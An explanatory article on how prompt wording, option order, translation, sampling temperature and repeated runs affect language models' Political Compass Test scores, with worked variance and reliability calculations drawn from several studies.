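# How prompt wording, option order and repeated runs change language models' political test scores

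## How a questionnaire turns a model's answers into a political position

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies make chatbots by training these models further to answer questions and follow instructions. Since the winter of 2022–23, researchers have been giving chatbots political questionnaires and scoring the replies as they would a voter's. They usually use the Political Compass Test (PCT), a free online questionnaire that the journalist Wayne Brittenden launched around 2000. Many of these studies place the models on the libertarian left. But the position shifts when a researcher rewords the question, lists the answers in another order or runs the test again, so it is unclear how much of the position comes from the model and how much from the way of asking. Any estimate of that has to start from how the test converts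 62 answers into two numbers.

### Sixty-two statements and four answers

The PCT consists of 62 single-sentence statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" or "all authority should be questioned". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) counts seven about one's country and the world, 14 about the economy, 18 about personal social values, 12 about wider society, five about religion and six about sex. The respondent answers each statement with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so someone who thinks a statement is half right or badly worded still has to agree or disagree with it.

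The website then returns two scores, each between -10 and +10. On the economic axis, negative numbers are left (the community or the state should run the economy) and positive numbers are right (the market should). On the social axis, negative numbers are libertarian (wanting more personal freedom) and positive numbers are authoritarian. A left-libertarian result is below zero on both axes.

A score of zero marks the centre of the questionnaire, which need not be the centre of any electorate. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to distinguish them. The issues that divide people have changed since 2001, but to their knowledge the questionnaire's statements and weights have not changed much. What counts as a moderate opinion also differs between countries. A score of -3 therefore puts a model three points to the left of the questionnaire's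 fixed centre, but not necessarily to the left of the public in Ohio or Slovenia.

The fixed format loses information, since an answer with reasons and exceptions must be reduced to one of four labels. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts this loss because four labels and two axes give a consistent basis for comparing many models at once. That seems reasonable for that purpose, provided that a model's labels don't change when the political content stays the same.

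### The scoring rule

The makers of the Political Compass Test do not publish the rule that turns answers into coordinates. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked around this by sending their models' answers to the test's own server and recording the scores it returned. This method doesn't show which answers produced a score.

In September 2026 Debevc and colleagues reported a reconstruction of the rule itself. They generated 372 complete sets of random answers, submitted each set to the website and noted the two coordinates. They then looked for weights that would reproduce the coordinates from the answers, on the assumption that each axis is a plain sum:

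coordinate = constant + w₁(answer to statement 1) + … + w₆₂(answer to statement 62)

Here w₁ is a table with one value for each of the four possible answers to statement 1, and so on, which makes 248 values per axis before any simplification. Many of these values are zero or mirror one another, so a few hundred sets of answers are enough to estimate them. The team fitted the weights on 322 sets and tested them on the remaining 50. The predictions differed from the website's figures by about 0.003 points on a 20-point scale. This close fit practically rules out a more complicated rule, such as one in which the answer to one statement changes how much another counts.

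Eighteen statements count only on the economic axis and 43 only on the social axis. One statement, that a genuine free market requires restrictions on multinationals' ability to create monopolies, counts on neither. It sounds economic, but when the team checked it by hand on the website, all four answers gave the same coordinates. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) uses the same split of 18 and 43. An earlier reconstruction by Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) had 17 and 45. Apart from the statement that counts on neither axis, the two versions differ on one item.

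Economic statements carry more weight than social ones because both axes are 20 points long, but the economic axis has only 18 statements and the social axis has 43. Changing the answer to an economic statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, with a range of 0.75 to 1.38 across statements. The same change on a social statement moves the social score by 0.47 points on average, with a range of 0.36 to 0.57.

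Debevc and colleagues put Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, at -2.73 on the economic axis when they gave it no political role to play. If its answers to three economic statements of average weight swung from the leftmost option to the rightmost, its score would rise by 3 × 1.11 = 3.33 points, to +0.60. Changing three of its 62 answers would therefore move the model from left to right. Three equally drastic reversals among the social statements would add only 1.41 points, so a model at -2.73 on the social axis would move to -1.32 and remain libertarian. It would take six such reversals to move it to the authoritarian side.

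### What random answers score

One way to judge whether a shift in score is large enough to deserve attention is to compare it with the scores of a respondent who ignores the statements and picks each of the four answers with equal probability. Over many runs, such a respondent averages zero on both axes, but the score from a single run can be some distance from zero. From the reconstructed weights, Debevc and colleagues calculate that a single random run has a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, which correspond to standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points.

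Roughly two in three random runs score within 2.0 points of zero on the economic axis, and about one in twenty scores more than 3.9 points from zero. Two random runs differ from each other, on average, by more than either differs from zero, and the standard deviation of the gap is about 2.8 points on the economic axis and 1.8 on the social. The economic score is noisier because its statements are few and heavily weighted, so errors are less likely to cancel out.

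The quadrant alone is a weak result for a single run. No statement counts on both axes, so a model that answers at random gets two independent scores, and one such run in four will come out left-libertarian. Distance from the centre distinguishes a random run from a meaningful one.

The same variances give a rough estimate of how much the score changes when a model switches between "disagree" and "agree", which may be all a wavering model does. If the four answers lie symmetrically around the middle of each statement's range, the figures imply a step of about 0.7 points between the two mild answers on an economic statement and about 0.25 on a social one. Evenly spaced answers would give much smaller steps, about 0.37 and 0.16. Under the symmetric estimate, an economic statement's effect on the score depends mostly on which side the model picks and rather little on how strongly. Four mild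 flips in the same direction would bring Gemma 3 12B from -2.73 to about zero. Flips in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the total might barely move even if the individual answers changed a lot.

A score near zero is therefore hard to interpret. It can come from moderate answers, from strong answers that cancel out, or from answers that don't depend on the statements. Debevc and colleagues found the last of these in Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of their eight models. Its most probable answer pointed in the left-libertarian direction for half of the statements, which is the share that guessing produces, so it would be a mistake to call the model centrist. In the larger models of both families they tested, the share rose with size, to about 0.7.

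Not every way of ignoring the statements' content gives a score of zero. A model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about +4.4 on the social axis.

### The parts of a prompt

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. Röttger and colleagues built test prompts with up to four parts: an opening question, the statement, the list of options and an instruction that pushes the model to choose. Many studies add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the user's message and that ordinary chatbot users never see. The opening question and the instruction to choose form the template, the text that stays the same for all 62 statements.

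| Part of the prompt | Example | What can change while the political content stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or framing text | A notice that the model is completing a political test | Its presence, its wording, any role it assigns |
| Opening question | "What is your opinion on the following proposition" | "View" or "thoughts" in place of "opinion" |
| Statement | "The rich are too highly taxed" | A paraphrase or a translation |
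| Options | The four answers, numbered 1 to 4 | Their order; letters in place of numbers |
| Answering instruction | "Only answer with the label" | Its wording, and how hard it presses |

Without an instruction to choose an answer, many models would not produce a score at all. Röttger and colleagues found in January 2024 that the models of the time often replied that they had no personal opinions unless the prompt told them to choose, and the test has no option for that reply. Even if a model makes the same forced choice every time, there is still a dispute about validity (whether the test measures what it is said to measure), because that choice may not reflect how the model usually behaves.

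Some changes don't belong to a single row of the table. Changing the language affects the whole prompt, and a translated statement may make a slightly different claim. The options list can come before or after the question. The order of the 62 statements matters only if the model can see more than one of them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues send each statement in a separate call with no conversation history, so earlier answers can't influence later ones, as they could if a researcher pasted the entire questionnaire into one conversation.

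Debevc and colleagues varied 14 languages, six framings (including no framing), five wordings of the instruction, two arrangements of question and options, four kinds of answer label and four orderings, which gives 13,440 possible configurations before anyone assigns the model a political role. They sampled 300 configurations for each model and condition. Every setting of each factor appeared about equally often, except that half of the samples had no framing text. Most earlier results rest on one template and a handful of runs, so they cover only one or a few of the possible configurations.

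### Two ways of reading an answer

The straightforward way to get an answer from the model is to let it write, then have a script search the text for one of the four answers. Kamal and colleagues did this, but some of their retrained models gave no usable reply to certain statements. Because the scoring needs all 62 answers, the team discarded any test with a missing answer. Of 2,880 planned administrations, 2,693 yielded a score. If the models that fail to answer also have unusual politics, the remaining scores are a biased sample, though nothing in the paper suggests that this happened.

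The other method uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of having it write one. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Debevc and colleagues end the prompt where the answer label would come next, take the logits of the four labels, and convert only those four into probabilities that add up to one. To get each statement's contribution to the score, they multiply the weight of each answer by its probability and add the four results.

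Suppose an undecided model gives the leftmost answer to an economic statement of average weight a probability of 60% and the rightmost 40%. If the model writes its answer, the statement adds either 0 or 1.11 points, counted from the left end, and the result may change between runs. If the researcher reads the probabilities instead, the statement adds 0.4 × 1.11 = 0.44 points every time. If the model were equally undecided on all 18 economic statements, its score from the label probabilities would stay the same, while its score from written answers would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. That deviation is slightly more than the guesser's 2.0, because the guesser picks a mild answer half the time.

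This method is steady, but it can hide refusals. The four probabilities always add up to one, so a model that was about to decline, with nearly all of its probability on the opening words of a refusal, still receives a complete set of answers. The method also needs access to the logits, which are available for models with openly released weights but which commercial chatbots often restrict. Because chatbot users read text rather than probabilities, Debevc and colleagues also ran a mixed procedure, in which the model first wrote a free answer and the researchers then read its label probabilities. Where both the text and the label were clear, they matched in 95.0% of cases, but in only 75.3% for Gemma 3 1B.

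Both methods depend on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each next token is. The model divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the tokens in play. At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. Lower values sharpen them and higher values flatten them. The 60–40 split from the example becomes about 69–31 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55–45 at 2. At zero, where the formula no longer applies, the model simply takes the most probable token, and 60–40 becomes 100–0.

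When a model writes its answers, the temperature determines how often they change between runs when its probabilities are split between options. When the score is calculated from the probabilities themselves, temperature adds no randomness, but a higher setting flattens the probabilities and moves each statement's score towards the middle of its range. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make the replies deterministic. At that setting, a model with a 51 to 49 split between two answers repeats its answer as reliably as one with a 99 to 1 split, as long as the prompt stays the same. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used 0.5 and repeated the test four times for every model and language. Debevc and colleagues used a temperature of 1 when scoring label probabilities.

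### The left-libertarian finding

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) reported mean PCT scores for 24 models of -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues, with newer models and scores averaged over their 300 configurations, again found the larger ones mostly in the left-libertarian quadrant when they assigned them no role. Guessing cannot account for 24 models that average so far from zero. A single run of one model is weaker evidence, because an economic score of -3.69 is a little under two of the guesser's standard deviations from the centre, although a social score of -4.19 is more than three. Rozado's 24 economic scores had a standard deviation of 1.74 points, less than the 2.0 for one guesser's scores across repeated runs, so ranking those models by economic score makes sense only if each of them answers far more steadily than a guesser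 does.

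## What it means for a political score to be reliable

A model may give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, but a different answer when one word of the prompt changes. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure attitudes and abilities with tests, has separate names for these two kinds of consistency. Psychologists defined them for people, who remember the last time they took a test, so the definitions need some adjusting for a model that has no memory of earlier runs.

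### Reliability without memory

Test-retest reliability is how closely scores agree when the same respondent takes the same test again. With people, the researcher has to wait long enough for them to forget their answers, but not so long that they change their minds. A model keeps no memory between separate calls, so a retest is another run, which can start a second later. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) points out that retesting a model therefore shows how much its answers to one fixed input vary, not whether a trait is stable over time.

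Some of that scatter comes from the random choice of tokens, some from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and some from providers' unannounced updates. A temperature of zero removes only the random choice, so Lin recommends retesting even then. Lin also warns about software that stores a reply and returns it when the same prompt is repeated, which would make any model look perfectly reliable.

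Parallel-forms reliability is how closely scores agree between versions of a test that are meant to be equivalent. For a model, the versions are prompts that mean the same thing but differ in wording or layout, such as a question instead of a command, or letters instead of numbers. Researchers need to check that the versions are equivalent, because if a new wording changes the claim, a different answer doesn't show that the score is unreliable. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) asked human annotators to judge its paraphrases for this reason.

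Internal consistency is how well the answers within one test fit together. Lin cites models that agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Debevc and colleagues measure it on the PCT by the share of answers that are left-libertarian. For Gemma 3 1B, that share was no higher than guessing would produce. Agreeing moves the score left on nine of the 18 economic statements and right on the other nine, so a model that agreed with everything would get 0.50, the same as a guesser. The 43 social statements divide 12 to 31, so a model that always gave the same answer could get 0.72 regardless of their content. To prevent this, the team calculates the share separately for the 12 and the 31 and averages the two.

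A low share means that the coordinate poorly predicts the answer on any single issue. This is not necessarily a fault in the test or the model, since someone can want both lower taxes and stronger unions.

None of these kinds of reliability guarantees validity. A test that gives erratic scores can't be valid, but a test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. One way to check validity is to compare the scores with behaviour outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that, if a sexism questionnaire is valid, a model that endorses its sexist statements should also write sexist reference letters. By the same reasoning, if the PCT is valid, a model that scores left on it should also slant its news summaries to the left.

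Sending one prompt a hundred times measures only test-retest reliability. All hundred runs share the same wording, language, option order and answer labels, so comparing them can't show how those choices affect the score. In a February 2024 literature review, Röttger and colleagues found 12 articles that gave the Political Compass Test (PCT) to language models. Only three had tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompts.

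### Coordinates, quadrants and rankings

A published result may be a coordinate (a model scores -3.7 on the economic axis), a quadrant (it is left-libertarian) or a ranking (it is further left than another model). Any one of these can be reliable even when the others aren't.

Suppose that changing the prompt moves a model's economic score with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and that the scores follow a normal curve. About 95% of single-prompt scores would then fall within two points of the model's average. The model's quadrant is more reliable the farther that average is from the axis. A model that averages -4.0 would almost never cross zero, while a model that averages -0.5 would score on the right with 31% of prompts.

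The reliability of the ranking depends on whether a change of prompt shifts the models' scores together. If every prompt shifted all models by the same amount, their order would never change, no matter how unreliable their coordinates were. If the shifts were independent, two models half a point apart would swap places in 36% of prompts.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the PCT in English, Spanish and French, and found that the models' quadrant was fairly steady but their ranking was not. All 15 economic scores were left of zero, and 14 of the 15 social scores were libertarian. The exception was the French score of GPT-3.5, an older model, which was +0.31, compared with -3.87 in English. Between English and each of the other languages, four or five of the ten pairs of models reversed their order on each axis, while randomly shuffling the models would reverse five on average. GPT-5.2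 was the most libertarian model in English, at -6.09. In French its score was even more libertarian, at -6.92, but it ranked third because GPT-4o and Mistral Large had moved further in that direction.

Some of these reversals mean little. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.064 points apart on the English social axis, so their order there was uncertain. A translation is also not quite a parallel form of the test, because it may change what a statement claims. Between Spanish and French, only one pair of models changed places on the social axis, and four pairs did on the economic axis.

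A political score also depends on which statements the test includes, and neither repeated runs nor new templates can reveal this source of instability. To examine it, Levy Yeyati and colleagues drew 18 statements at random from the 18 economic ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shift between languages. They did this 10,000 times. A shift that keeps its sign in nearly all of these resampled questionnaires doesn't depend on one or two statements. They found that the movement between English and Spanish was rather concentrated, with five statements accounting for 57% of the total absolute movement on the economic axis and 38% on the social axis.

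### Splitting the variance

Test-retest and parallel-forms reliability correspond to two parts of a score's variance. Debevc and colleagues separate them with an identity known as the law of total variance, where C is the coordinate and s is the configuration (one complete choice of template, option order, answer labels, language and framing text):

Var[C] = E_s[Var(C | s)] + Var_s(E[C | s])

Var(C | s) is the variance of the score over many runs with one configuration held fixed. The average of that variance over all configurations, E_s[Var(C | s)], is called the response entropy, although it is an ordinary variance in squared compass points. E[C | s] is the model's average score under one configuration, and the variance of those averages across configurations, Var_s(E[C | s]), is the prompt sensitivity.

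The undecided model from the earlier example, split 60–40 on every economic statement, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. If the split is the same under every prompt, the response entropy is 2.3², or about 5.3, and the prompt sensitivity is zero. Another model might always give the same answers when a prompt is repeated, but different answers under different prompts. Its response entropy is zero, and all of its variance is prompt sensitivity. A test that only repeated one prompt would miss that variance and make the model look perfectly reliable.

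In the models that Debevc and colleagues tested, the economic axis had higher response entropy than the other axis, as expected given its few, heavily weighted statements. But it had less of the prompt sensitivity that no single feature of the prompt explained. These differences roughly offset each other, so the two axes had similar total variances.

### What a hundred runs can establish

A hypothetical example shows how much this can affect a published margin of error. Suppose a model's average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and its score varies between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a researcher runs one prompt 100 times, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, appears to be 0.5/√100 = 0.05 points.

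That figure is correct for the model's average under that particular prompt. For its average over all the prompts the researcher might reasonably have chosen, the standard error with P prompts and R runs of each is

standard error = √(1.0²/P + 0.5²/(P × R))

With one prompt and 100 runs, this gives √(1 + 0.0025), or about 1.00, which is twenty times the reported value. Even a million runs would not bring it below 1, because the first term depends only on the number of prompts.

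| How the researcher spends 100 runs | Standard error for the average over prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 runs | 1.00 |
| 20 prompts, 5 runs each | 0.23 |
| 100 prompts, 1 run each | 0.11 |

Two teams that each chose a single prompt would publish scores 1.1 points apart on average, each with a stated error of 0.05. They might well conclude that the model had changed between their tests.

The formula assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the set of interest. If twenty paraphrases all list "strongly disagree" first, averaging over them does not remove any effect of that option order.

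### The design of Debevc and colleagues

Measuring prompt sensitivity requires varying many features of the prompt at once, which Debevc and colleagues designed their September 2026 study to do. They tested eight open models from two families: Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. They ran each model at the usual 16-bit precision and again with its parameters rounded to 8 bits and to 4 bits, a common way to fit a model into less memory.

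The team tested the models under six conditions. In the base condition the prompt assigned no political role, and in the other five it assigned a libertarian-left, libertarian-right, authoritarian-left, authoritarian-right or centrist one. The role description could be short or long and came in five wordings, which raises the number of possible configurations from 13,440 to 134,400. The team drew 300 configurations for each combination of model, precision and condition, for a total of 43,200 administrations of the PCT and about 2.7 million readings of a model's label probabilities.

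Latin hypercube sampling spreads the settings of each feature evenly across the 300 configurations. Each of the 14 languages appears about 21 times, each of the five instruction wordings 60 times, and each of the four orderings 75 times. The method shuffles the settings for each feature separately, then takes one from each feature to make a configuration. Simple random draws would give equal shares only on average, and one language could easily come up 29 times and another 14.

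The 300 configurations cover individual features evenly but include few examples of each combination. There are 70 ways to pair a language with an instruction wording, so each pair occurs about four times. With the four orderings, there are 280 combinations, or about one configuration for each. The design can therefore estimate each feature's average effect, but it can't establish whether, say, one instruction has an unusual effect in Persian when the options are reversed.

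To separate the features, the team used an analysis of variance. It treats each score as a sum:

coordinate = overall mean + effect of language + effect of framing + effect of instruction + … + residual

The team fits the effects so that the residuals are as small as possible. It then converts the variance that each feature explains on its own into a standard deviation in compass points. A value of 0.5 for language would mean that changing the language typically moves the score by about half a point. The residual is the variation that the separate effects don't explain, including effects that occur only when certain settings are combined. Prompt sensitivity combines the explained and residual parts.

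The team ran this analysis separately for each political role. If models gave more extreme answers in English, for instance, a left-wing role would move further left and a right-wing role further right. Pooling the roles would cancel these shifts and hide the effect of language. The researchers put little weight on statistical significance because, with 5,400 configurations per model, nearly any real effect is significant, however small. The size of the effect in points is more informative.

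The design gives a better estimate than a single prompt, but the estimate is an average over the prompts the team chose. Only one in 14 of those prompts is in English, so the average may differ from what an English-speaking user would find. None of the models has more than 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial chatbots may be more or less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

### How steady people are

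Kamal and colleagues hold models to a strict standard. They write that people give the same answers to these tests however a question is framed, and they see models' failure to do so as a reason to doubt the tests. But their experiments involved only models, and survey research suggests that people are less consistent than the paper claims.

In a classic case from the early 1940s, the survey researcher Rugg asked half of a sample whether public speeches against democracy should be forbidden, and 54% said yes. He asked the other half whether such speeches should be allowed, and 75% said no. The choice of verb changed the share opposed to the speeches by 21 percentage points. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reports that later studies sometimes failed to find this effect or found the opposite, but that a meta-analysis confirmed it overall.

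Holleman and colleagues tested the same thing on a website that recommends parties to voters, before the 2014 municipal election in Utrecht. As in the PCT, users say how far they agree with short political statements. The researchers reworded 16 of the 30 statements and assigned visitors to a version at random. In six statements they exchanged words such as "allowed" and "banned", and in ten they added or removed a negation such as "not". Both kinds of rewording affected the answers of the 31,112 users, even though users had a reason to answer carefully because they wanted useful advice. The effects were stronger among people with less education and less interest in politics.

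So Kamal and colleagues overstate how steady people's answers are. Still, replacing "allow" with "ban" changes what the respondent has to endorse, so it is a bigger change than replacing "opinion" with "view". The evidence on purely formal changes is closer to their claim. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* cites earlier research in which reversing the answer options or changing a sentence's end punctuation had little or no effect on people's answers. It therefore counts a model as reliable under such changes only if nearly all of its answers stay the same.

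People also answer inconsistently when the wording doesn't change. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites average reliabilities that the sociologist Duane Alwin calculated from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. On a scale where 1 means no random error, they were 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for the rest. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, which used interviews from 2006 to 2014, found that 62 of 293 items were above 0.85, 71 were between 0.70 and 0.85, and 160 were below 0.70. Factual questions were again more reliable than opinion questions.

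A person who answers a question differently two years later may have changed their mind, which doesn't make the question unreliable. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) therefore treats human retest correlations as a lower bound on reliability. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from surveys that interviewed the same people three times. A third interview helps distinguish real changes of mind from careless answers, because a real change tends to last until the next interview and a careless answer doesn't.

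These coefficients compare the error with the differences between people, so they don't directly show how far one person's PCT score would move, but they allow a rough estimate. If a population's answers to each statement were spread evenly over the four options, the variances of the economic statements would add up to 3.91, as they do for a guesser. At a reliability of 0.67, about a third of that variance is error, giving an error standard deviation of 1.1 points on the economic axis. The same calculation gives 0.7 points on the social axis. Both estimates assume that PCT statements are about as reliable as the survey's opinion questions and that errors on different statements are independent. By this estimate, a model whose economic score varies by one point between runs is about as steady as a person.

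Many current models probably meet this standard when the prompt stays fixed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models play the same 30 survey respondents 20 times each. It calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between respondents rather than from repetition. The values ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three other models, with a median of 0.87. Of the 31 models, 23 matched or exceeded a published human value of 0.78. However, playing assigned respondents is a different task from answering without a role, and large differences between respondents raise the coefficient.

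The human retest figures are a standard only for response entropy, because the interviewers repeated their questions word for word. For prompt sensitivity, the standard depends on what the researcher changes. People's answers would hardly change if the options were listed in reverse order, so a model whose answers do change is less consistent than people are. If "allow" becomes "forbid", some change in answers is normal, so a fair test would put both versions to people as well.

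## Repeated runs and sampling temperature

When a researcher gives a model the same questionnaire twice with the same prompt, the two scores can differ, mostly because the model samples its tokens at random. The size of that difference is a baseline for judging the effects of wording and option order. If a score shifts by half a point after a wording change, that is weak evidence that the wording mattered when scores also vary by half a point between identical runs.

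### A hundred runs of ChatGPT

In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 62 Political Compass Test statements 100 times, in a new random order each time. According to the University of East Anglia, they did the research in spring 2023 using version 3.5, so the results describe an early version of ChatGPT.

The team coded the answers from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree") and averaged them with a bootstrap. For each statement, they drew 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, allowing repeats, and took the mean, doing this 1,000 times. The spread of those means shows how uncertain the average answer is, but not how much a single run may differ from it.

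Answers varied considerably from run to run. On the least steady statement, they ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a standard deviation of 0.91, compared with 1.12 for random guessing. The standard deviation was at least 0.67 for the five least steady statements, at most 0.32 for the five steadiest, and in between for the other 52. Motoki and colleagues also plotted every run on the compass and found that runs with the same instructions landed in different places, sometimes on opposite sides of an axis.

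These figures allow a rough estimate of how much compass scores vary between runs. Suppose that each statement flips from "agree" to "disagree" in one run in five, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4 flips per statement. Each flip moves the economic score by about 0.7 points or the social score by about 0.25. If the flips are independent, the standard deviation between runs is √18 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 1.2 points, on the economic axis and about 0.7 on the social axis. It would be smaller if the answers mostly varied between "agree" and "strongly agree", but Motoki and colleagues report that changes from "disagree" to "agree" are common.

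The amount of noise also depended on the persona the team asked ChatGPT to adopt. On the statement where its ordinary answers had a standard deviation of 0.91, the figure was 1.15 when it played an average Democrat, slightly higher than for random guessing, and 0.44 when it played a radical Democrat. Noise measured under one set of instructions therefore may not apply to another.

This noise barely affects the team's main result, which doesn't use the coordinates. They compared ChatGPT's average answer to each statement with its average answer when it played a Democrat or a Republican. Across the 62 statements, the correlation was 0.96 for the Democrat role and -0.12 for the Republican role. With 100 runs, the standard error of an average answer is at most about 0.15 on the four-answer scale, with or without a role. That is far too small to produce a correlation of 0.96 by chance. All the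 runs shared the same prompt wording, so the result could still depend on it.

However, this design cannot isolate sampling noise if the model could see earlier statements while answering later ones, because the scatter between runs would then combine the random choice of tokens with the effect of statement order. Motoki and colleagues shuffled the statements partly to prevent biases from context, so they evidently took that possibility seriously. Since every run had a new order, the two causes can't be separated. Running each of ten orders ten times would have separated them. The shuffling was sensible for estimating an average, because 100 different orders represent the possible orders better than ten do.

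### Repetition with nothing else changed

Levy Yeyati and colleagues did four runs at a temperature of 0.5. They chose this setting because at zero the runs would be nearly identical, and counting them as independent observations would exaggerate the sample size. They sent each statement in a separate call, so statement order did not contribute to the variation they measured.

They report the variance of the scores across the four runs. Its square root gives the standard deviation in compass points:

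| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Economic, French | Social, English | Social, Spanish | Social, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Large | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

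Four runs are too few to estimate any one of these numbers precisely. If the scores follow a normal curve, the true value could plausibly be about 0.6 to 3.7 times the figure shown. GPT-4o's 0.00 means that its four Spanish runs happened to give the same economic score, and a fifth might have differed. Pooling all 15 combinations of model and language is more reliable, and gives a scatter of about 0.42 points on the economic axis and 0.28 on the social. These values are roughly a fifth of a guesser's scatter, and less than half of the error estimated earlier for a person who takes the test twice.

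GPT-3.5's scores on the English economic axis had a spread of only 0.28 points, compared with the rough estimate of 1.2 for the ChatGPT of spring 2023. The temperature, the shuffled order, a change in the model or a mistaken assumption in the estimate could each explain the difference.

Half a point of noise matters more when the models being compared have similar scores. In English, the average distance between two of the five models was 0.58 points on the economic axis. If a researcher ran each model once, noise alone would give the gap between two of them a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so an economic ranking of these five from single runs would be almost useless. Single runs would be more reliable on the social axis, where the average distance was 1.04 points and the noise in the gap was about 0.5. Averaging four runs, as the team did, halves the noise on both axes. The noise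 would also matter less among models that are further apart, such as the 24 in Rozado's study, whose economic scores had a standard deviation of 1.74.

The larger shifts between languages clearly exceed the variation between runs. The largest was the 4.78 points between GPT-3.5's English and French economic scores, while the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.09 for any shift. Between English and Spanish, four shifts kept their sign when the team resampled the statements, and these were 2.7 to 4.4 times the standard deviation of a single-run shift. This comparison is conservative because each published shift averages four runs, which halves its standard error, so the shifts are between five and nine standard errors. In contrast, GPT-5.2's economic scores in English and Spanish differed by 0.09 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

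### Why two studies of temperature disagree

If sampling causes the scatter, lowering the temperature should make scores more reliable. Two studies tested how temperature affects PCT scores, and their results at first seem to conflict.

Kamal and colleagues gave the test to four small open models. They ran it 80 times on each model, using ten prompts with every combination of two values for three settings. The settings were temperature, top-k (which restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens) and the number of beams (the candidate texts that the software extends in parallel before keeping the most probable). For each setting, they compared the average score of the about 40 tests at one value with the average at the other.

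Temperature made no detectable difference. The smallest of its eight p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect) was 0.47. Top-k had no detectable effect either. Changing the number of beams shifted Falcon 3's scores on both axes and Llama 3's on the social axis, though the paper's discussion mentions only Falcon. A wider beam search can consistently settle on a different answer from a narrower one, so this effect isn't sampling noise.

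This null result doesn't rule out a small effect of temperature. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across the ten prompts, a comparison of 40 tests at each temperature will usually miss a true difference of less than about 0.4 points. The paper also doesn't give the two temperatures.

Kamal and colleagues also ran the 8 Values test, a questionnaire similar to the PCT. For Falcon and Mistral, the statistic comparing the average scores at the two temperatures was below 10⁻²⁸, so the averages were equal apart from rounding error. Randomly sampled tests would almost never agree so exactly. Either the software took the most probable token at both settings, or the two models gave one answer to each question such a high probability that sampling never changed the result. In either case, these results can't show how temperature affects a model whose answers vary under sampling.

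Debevc and colleagues studied how temperature affects the spread of scores rather than their average. They recalculated the scores of their four largest models from the label probabilities at temperatures from 0 to 2. Total variability stayed roughly constant. At high temperatures, most of it was response entropy (variation in answers to the same prompt), while at low temperatures more of it was prompt sensitivity (variation caused by changing the prompt).

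An example with one statement and two prompts shows how this happens. Under prompt A the model agrees with a probability of 60%, and under prompt B with a probability of 40%. Count "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as 0:

| Temperature | Chance of "agree", prompt A | Chance of "agree", prompt B | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 0.247 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
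| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.213 | 0.037 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

At a temperature of 1, the model's answers vary between runs under both prompts, and the choice of prompt hardly affects them. At a temperature of 0, the model gives the same answer every time it sees the same prompt, but that answer depends entirely on which prompt is used. The average over both prompts is 0.5 in every row, so comparing averages, as Kamal and colleagues did, would show no effect of temperature. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model.

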